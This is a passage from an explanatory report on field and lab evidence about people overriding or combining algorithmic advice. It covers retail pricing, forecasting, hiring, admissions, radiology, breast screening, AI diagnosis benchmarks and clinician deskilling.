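Blocking the worst discounts in the first experiment raised prices by roughly a third. Zalando sold far fewer items but made more profit from them. The 237 percent gain sounds larger than it was because total profit had been close to zero at the managers' prices, with some of these products losing money.

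In the second experiment, blocking every discount had no clear effect on profit on average, but it caused a large loss among the higher-ranked discounts, where the managers had been right to cut prices. A company that looked only at the average might conclude that its managers made no difference, when it could have earned more by keeping their good discounts and blocking their bad ones.

The forecasts could identify good overrides even though the algorithm had used the same forecasts to choose a different price. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's safety limits, which cap the discount and how much a price can change in a week. These limits prevent a bad forecast from causing a disaster, but they also prevent some profitable price cuts. A manager can go beyond them, and a cut that the forecast also favours is more likely to be a good idea. The experiments did not vary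 the limits, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The ranking needs more testing too. Low-ranked discounts did a lot of harm in the first experiment and perhaps a little in the second. The two percentages are relative to different levels of profit, and the experiments covered different countries and periods, but the contrast suggests that the benefit of blocking can vary a lot. Two weeks is also a short time to measure the effects of fashion discounts. A coat that Zalando doesn't sell at a discount in January may need a bigger discount in March, and neither experiment's results would include that loss.

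### New car parts and old ones

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested whether a retailer of replacement car parts profited from letting its merchants overrule a data-driven tool. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profit by nearly 6 percent. They raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it on established products and those in decline.

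This pattern makes sense if the merchants' private information matters most when the tool has little data. A part for a new car has a short sales history, so a merchant who talks to suppliers may have a better idea of future demand than the tool does. When a part has sold steadily for ten years, the tool has plenty of data and the merchant has little to add.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests dividing the work accordingly. Buyers could choose which products to stock, and the algorithm could use their choices to calculate how much to send to each store. Buyers would still contribute what they had learned without having to adjust thousands of individual quantities.

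### Averaging two forecasts

People may have useful private information and still combine it badly with a model's forecast. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own forecast with the model's and give their own forecast the same weight every time. If that weight is w, then

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × model's forecast.

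Suppose a shop manager predicts next week's sales of sandals and boots by giving equal weight to their own forecast and the model's. The manager has a hunch about the sandals but no information that the model lacks. However, the manager has learned that a television star will wear the boots on Saturday, which is not in the model's data.

| | Sandals | Boots |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
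| Manager's own forecast | 140 | 200 |
| Average of the two | 120 | 150 |
| Actual sales | 100 | 200 |

The manager relies too little on the model for the sandals and orders 20 pairs too many, then relies on it too much for the boots and orders 50 pairs too few. Changing w would not solve this. The error is 40 × w for the sandals and 100 × (1 − w) for the boots, so any change that reduces one error increases the other. The manager would do better to start from the model's forecast each time and decide how much the private information should change it. Here, it should leave the sandal forecast unchanged and raise the boot forecast by 100 pairs.

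Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants in online experiments to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Constant averaging increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. Telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced their error by 25 percent, even when they could not see how it combined them. A manager who knows that the forecast already accounts for the season can avoid adjusting for summer again, the kind of double counting that went wrong at the Dutch student-grant agency. In another experiment, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced the error by 34 percent.

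This may also explain why the lenders who adjusted their credit model with a slider could do well, if they mostly moved it when they had news about a customer. But forecasting in an online experiment is simpler than running a shop, because the researchers decide what private information each person has.

### Less effort with a better model

People have to look at cases carefully to spot the ones that need an override, and they may look less carefully when the model is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. They had to select every candidate whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. The CVs described real people who had taken a standard international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check each decision against the candidate's test result.

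Some recruiters worked alone, while others received recommendations that were right 75, 85 or 100 percent of the time. The instructions gave the accuracy, and the recruiters could confirm it in a practice round with feedback. They earned a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

Recruiters with the 85 percent model were less accurate than those with the 75 percent model. They spent less time on each CV and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The difference came mainly from experienced recruiters, who could improve on the weaker model's advice when they made the effort. With the perfect model, experience was a disadvantage, because experienced recruiters sometimes overruled advice that was always right.

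Dell'Acqua uses a formal model to show that laziness may be a sensible choice for the recruiter. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 point to the recruiter. Checking a CV thoroughly always reveals the right answer but takes 0.2 points of effort, so it is worth 0.8 points overall. If the hiring algorithm is right 75 percent of the time, following it without checking is worth 0.75 points, so the recruiter checks every CV and gets them all right. If the algorithm is right 85 percent of the time, following it is worth 0.85 points, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 15 percent wrong. The more accurate algorithm leaves the recruiter better off but the employer with worse decisions, because only the recruiter bears the effort of checking.

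Real recruiters make mistakes even when they check, so a better model won't always lead to worse decisions. Instead of buying a worse model, an employer can also divide the cases between the model and people. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) conclude that the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the AI's predictions for the rest added almost no benefit.

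Algorithms could also give advice only where people are likely to need it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked online participants to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions each and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. People who received its advice made better decisions than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone, which is unusual in studies of this kind.

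### Aversion, appreciation and the worst recommendations

Psychologists disagree about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it was more accurate than the human alternative, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found instead that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. It also cites older experiments in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it fail. Much of the conflict can be explained by what people are comparing the algorithm with, since someone can trust an algorithm more than a stranger and still trust themselves more than either. Similarly, Agarwal and Moehring found that people made too little use of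 the AI mainly because they overestimated their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI. For an employer, the average level of trust matters less than whether people overrule the algorithm in the right cases.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 66 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate person when they had to delegate a decision completely. That share rose by 7 percentage points when participants could adjust the recommendation, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. They were least likely to intervene when the recommendation was furthest from the truth, and when they did intervene in those cases, they made smaller adjustments.

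The hotline staff in Allegheny County did better with scores that were too low, probably because they could check the scores against the call and the family's records. A person without independent evidence may be unable to tell a terrible recommendation from a good one. Letting that person adjust the result makes the system more popular but not more accurate.

### Two scores for the same applicant

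People can also protect a decision from a model's arbitrary errors by giving little weight to its score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective American university with 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that used the same facts about applicants but were trained on slightly different historical data. The models predicted admission about equally well but put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random.

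An applicant might therefore get an 8 from one model and a 5 from the other for no good reason. If officers followed the scores, which one they happened to see would affect who got in. Lee and colleagues found little evidence of this. On average, showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

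This setting was harder for a model than the CV screening in Cowgill's experiment. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and they were trying to assemble a varied class rather than predict a single outcome. The models were trained to predict past admission decisions, so at best they could imitate earlier officers, who had more information.

The same result could mean that the officers used the score wisely or that they hardly used it at all. The university introduced it partly to help officers decide which applications to read first, and a score could help with that without changing the final decision. Every application in the comparison came with one of the two scores, so the university would need a model-off group to learn whether having a score changed whom it admitted.

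## Medicine: doctors reading scans with AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, a comparison the admissions study lacked. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and they changed their answers when they saw its predictions, but on average their answers did not become more accurate.

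### Four ways to read the same X-ray

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospital system. The radiologist always saw the X-ray, and in some readings also saw the AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's history, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

The AI, CheXpert, learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image, so only the doctor has the patient's history. A cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, blood is more likely, which makes cancer more likely too.

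For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most of the radiologists read each patient's case only once. A group of 33 read the same 60 cases in all four ways, waiting at least two weeks before reading a case again. This let the researchers compare a doctor's answers about the same X-ray with and without the AI.

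To judge the answers, the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case. They counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50 percent. This avoids the selective-labels gap in hospital records, where doctors order further tests mainly for patients who already look ill. But it measures agreement with experts, so if all five specialists overlooked a tumour, a radiologist who spotted it would get a worse score. The results were similar under several other definitions of a correct answer.

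The AI had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78 percent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88, but seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy. It reduced the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18 percent and made them about 4 percent slower. The patient's history reduced their average error by 4 percent, so the doctors had useful information that the AI lacked.

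Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle of the range. It helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been correctly confident that nothing was wrong. About 48 percent of the radiologists improved. Experience did not reliably predict who would benefit. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy.

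### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

More information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the losses need an explanation. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. They described each final answer as

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the condition. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to give that prediction for a patient with the condition than for one without it. An ideal reasoner sets b and d to 1 and measures the strength after allowing for what they already know. The researchers' best estimates for the radiologists were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

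The low value of b reflects the first mistake, which is giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a condition, and the AI makes a prediction that is nine times more common among patients without it. If the two judgements are independent, the odds should fall from 1 to 1/9, a probability of 10 percent. A radiologist who gives the AI a weight of 0.26 lowers the probability only to 36 percent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight.

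Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but it doesn't explain why some radiologists did worse. A doctor who makes this mistake still adjusts their judgement in the right direction, so any decision that changes as a result should improve.

The second mistake is to treat the AI's reading as independent of the radiologist's, although both come largely from the same image. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the probability at 40 percent. The AI has analysed the same shadow and gives 30 percent. Because 30 is well above 10, the radiologist treats it as further evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, raises the probability to about 50 percent, which counts the shadow twice. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure when such a shadow is dangerous, 30 percent is reassuring, and the radiologist should have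 lowered the estimate.

The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap misled radiologists in 22.5 percent of readings. In those readings, showing them the AI's prediction moved their answers about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. These estimates assume that the probabilities radiologists gave without the AI capture what they knew. The finding that uncertain predictions do harm doesn't depend on that assumption, because it comes directly from the experiment.

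People who averaged forecasts with a constant weight did better when they knew which facts the algorithm used. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but a doctor can't work out from this how much of a particular prediction repeats what they have already seen. The radiologists had looked at only fifty example predictions beforehand, and more practice might help.

### Giving each scan to the AI or the doctor

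If radiologists can't combine the AI's reading with their own well, a hospital may do better to use only one of the two for each scan. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options at every level of the AI's prediction: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI. They chose the option with the lowest total cost of mistakes and doctors' time.

In a simplified example, missing a condition costs $1,000 and a radiologist's time costs $10. When a well-calibrated AI gives a probability of 0.5 percent, ruling the condition out costs $5 on average. Even a radiologist who never made mistakes would cost $10, so the AI should decide alone. When the AI gives 30 percent, ruling the condition out costs $300 on average. A radiologist might reduce the average cost of mistakes to $200 working alone, or to $220 after seeing the AI's uncertain prediction, so the hospital should send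 the scan to the radiologist and hide the prediction.

The researchers' results for cloudy areas in the lungs follow this pattern. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more scans, up to about half, and should read most of those without the AI. The assignment with the fewest costly mistakes would also save about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per patient, compared with having a radiologist read every scan unaided. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more scans should go to radiologists using the AI. Two of the same researchers reached a similar conclusion in their study of fact-checking.

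No hospital has tested this assignment. The calculation covers one condition at a time, but a scan that is clear of pneumonia may show a broken rib. Radiologists may also read scans differently if they know they receive only the ones the AI could not classify confidently. In the United States, most approved AI tools are meant to support a doctor rather than replace one, so a hospital might not be allowed to try this assignment.

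Automating the confident cases would also create a new selective-labels gap. If no doctor looks at the scans the AI clears, the hospital will learn of a missed condition only when the patient comes back ill. The hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, like the tax office's random audits, without telling them the AI's conclusion.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

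A breast-screening programme in Sweden tried a more cautious division of labour between radiologists and AI on real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

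The table combines figures from three sources: an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*; the medical reference service epocrates; and HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
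| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. False positives did not rise noticeably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. That analysis found a smaller difference in detection (6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without), which narrowly missed statistical significance.

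The latest results concern interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They are the false negatives that matter most, although some were too small to see at the time of the scan.

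Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI support, but chance could easily explain the difference. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the true effect could be anything from about 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a reduction the AI achieved. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin. It did show that, which is valuable for a programme short of radiologists.

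The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity with AI support is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. It would have been 78.4 percent even if the interval rate had stayed at 1.76.

Screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI support found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. That screening would probably have found many of them at a later stage. The expert panel regards the extra detections as a benefit because most of the cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could test whether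 the AI found cancers earlier, because the women in its group should then have fewer left to find.

### What stored scans cannot show

Before the trial, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who had developed interval cancers. They checked whether it gave each mammogram a high risk score and marked the right place.

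A test like this can show that a scan contained visible signs of cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who looked back at the scans from 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme found such signs in only 37. This gives a rough idea of how many cancers a better human reader could have caught.

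But all of these women had cancer, so their scans can't be used to measure false alarms. Adding scans from healthy women would solve only part of the problem. If the AI flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared, her records usually contain no biopsy, so nobody knows whether she had a small cancer at the time.

Stored scans also can't show what radiologists would have done with the AI's advice. Suppose an AI marks 100 cancers that radiologists had missed. In a live programme, radiologists might believe 40 of the marks and dismiss the other 60 as false alarms. If the programme also drops the second reader for most women, it might miss 30 cancers that this reader would have found. The net gain would be 10 cancers.

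The MASAI trial measures the net result of using the AI because the researchers randomly assigned some women to a model-off group, whose scans were read without it. Both groups therefore had about the same number of cancers to find. The researchers could then count the cancers in each group over the next two years without knowing what each radiologist thought of each mark.

The trial can't show which part of the system helped, because the AI both decided how many radiologists read a scan and showed them where to look. A mark may be easier to use than a probability because a radiologist can examine the marked spot directly. But the benefit may instead have come from giving the riskiest scans a second reading. The trial also compared one radiologist plus an AI against two radiologists, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without an AI. So the Swedish result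 is compatible with theirs, and it doesn't prove that radiologists combine the evidence well.

In another Swedish study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than double reading alone. It prevents the AI's mistakes from influencing the first two opinions, but it saves less of the radiologists' time.

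### When the combination beats the better partner

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together in many fields, including medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse.

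When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on the people alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did about 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

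A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who can barely distinguish real reviews from fake ones have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

People working with an AI usually did better than people working alone, as with the hotel reviews. A hospital that now relies on doctors could therefore gain from giving them an AI, even if the AI would do better by itself. The average also covers very different tasks. Combinations tended to lose on tasks that involved making a decision and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of text, though few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

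The AI in these experiments is now several years old. The newer evidence from radiology fits the pattern, since the AI was better than most of the doctors and combining the two lost that advantage. As AI improves, adding a person will tend to make the result worse on more tasks. That is an extrapolation, because people may also learn to use better systems more effectively. The hiring experiment in which an algorithm advised people only where they were likely to need it shows that a combination can beat the algorithm alone, even when the algorithm is better than the people.

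### AI against doctors on difficult cases

The radiologists' AI could only recognise a fixed list of conditions in an image, but current systems can work through a whole diagnosis. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI reported that its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of a set of very hard cases, while general physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and physicians 47 percent.

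*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. The researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A second AI holds the full case file and reveals only the information requested. A third compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests.

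MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of the most likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. In the earlier version, the panel was slightly more accurate than the same language model on its own and cut the cost of tests by more than two thirds.

*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that in another study OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency department cases. The best AI now clearly outperforms a general physician on written cases.

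The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. Without reference materials, the physicians solved only 22 percent of the hard cases, so a good part of their success depended on access to textbooks and the internet. Park (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, also relays TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams rather than to general physicians.

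The simulation leaves out much of the work of producing a written case, such as examining the patient, noticing which signs matter and describing them in medical language. A real patient may forget a symptom, hide how much they drink or get worse while waiting for a test. Published puzzles also have diagnoses worth publishing, whereas most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing serious. A set of puzzles can't show how often a system would send such people for needless scans.

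When a player orders a test that the real doctors never did, the AI with the case file invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal that the doctors hadn't ordered it. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the AI's answers found problems with only eight. However, an invented result fits the known diagnosis, whereas real test results are sometimes misleading.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation of Microsoft's system did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To learn whether the system helps, the hospital would need a comparison group of patients whose doctors don't use it.

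### When doctors get used to the AI

Doctors can come to override an AI less often as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year.

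The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, like the recruiters who put in less effort when they had a better model. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which would give them a reason to check less. Patients' death rate did not change, which is reassuring, but death rate is a crude measure of whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on which radiologist read the scan.

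A colonoscopy study raises the further possibility that doctors lose some of the skill they need to override an AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen, and randomised trials have found that they help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI after using it regularly.

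In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Loss of skill is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors were much busier and may have hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, a lower share than before the AI was introduced. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help, or something else also changed. Doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies would also have had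 to lose skill in only three months, which is a short time, though they could quickly get into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark something.

If the effect is real, it weakens the kind of override that patients most need. A doctor who sees a mark on a harmless fold can look again and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a growth, the doctor has to notice it unaided. If the AI marks 90 of every 100 growths, a doctor who once found half of the other 10 would find 4 instead of 5 after a one-fifth fall in unaided detection, like the one in Poland. A hospital would hardly notice that difference. The decline would matter far more if a software update or a new camera caused the AI to miss half of all growths, because doctors would then miss 30 in every 100 instead of 25.

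A hospital can't detect this decline from examinations in which doctors use the AI. It could switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did for a trial, and track how many growths doctors find by themselves. This would also give the doctors practice, but patients examined on those days would lose whatever benefit the AI provides.
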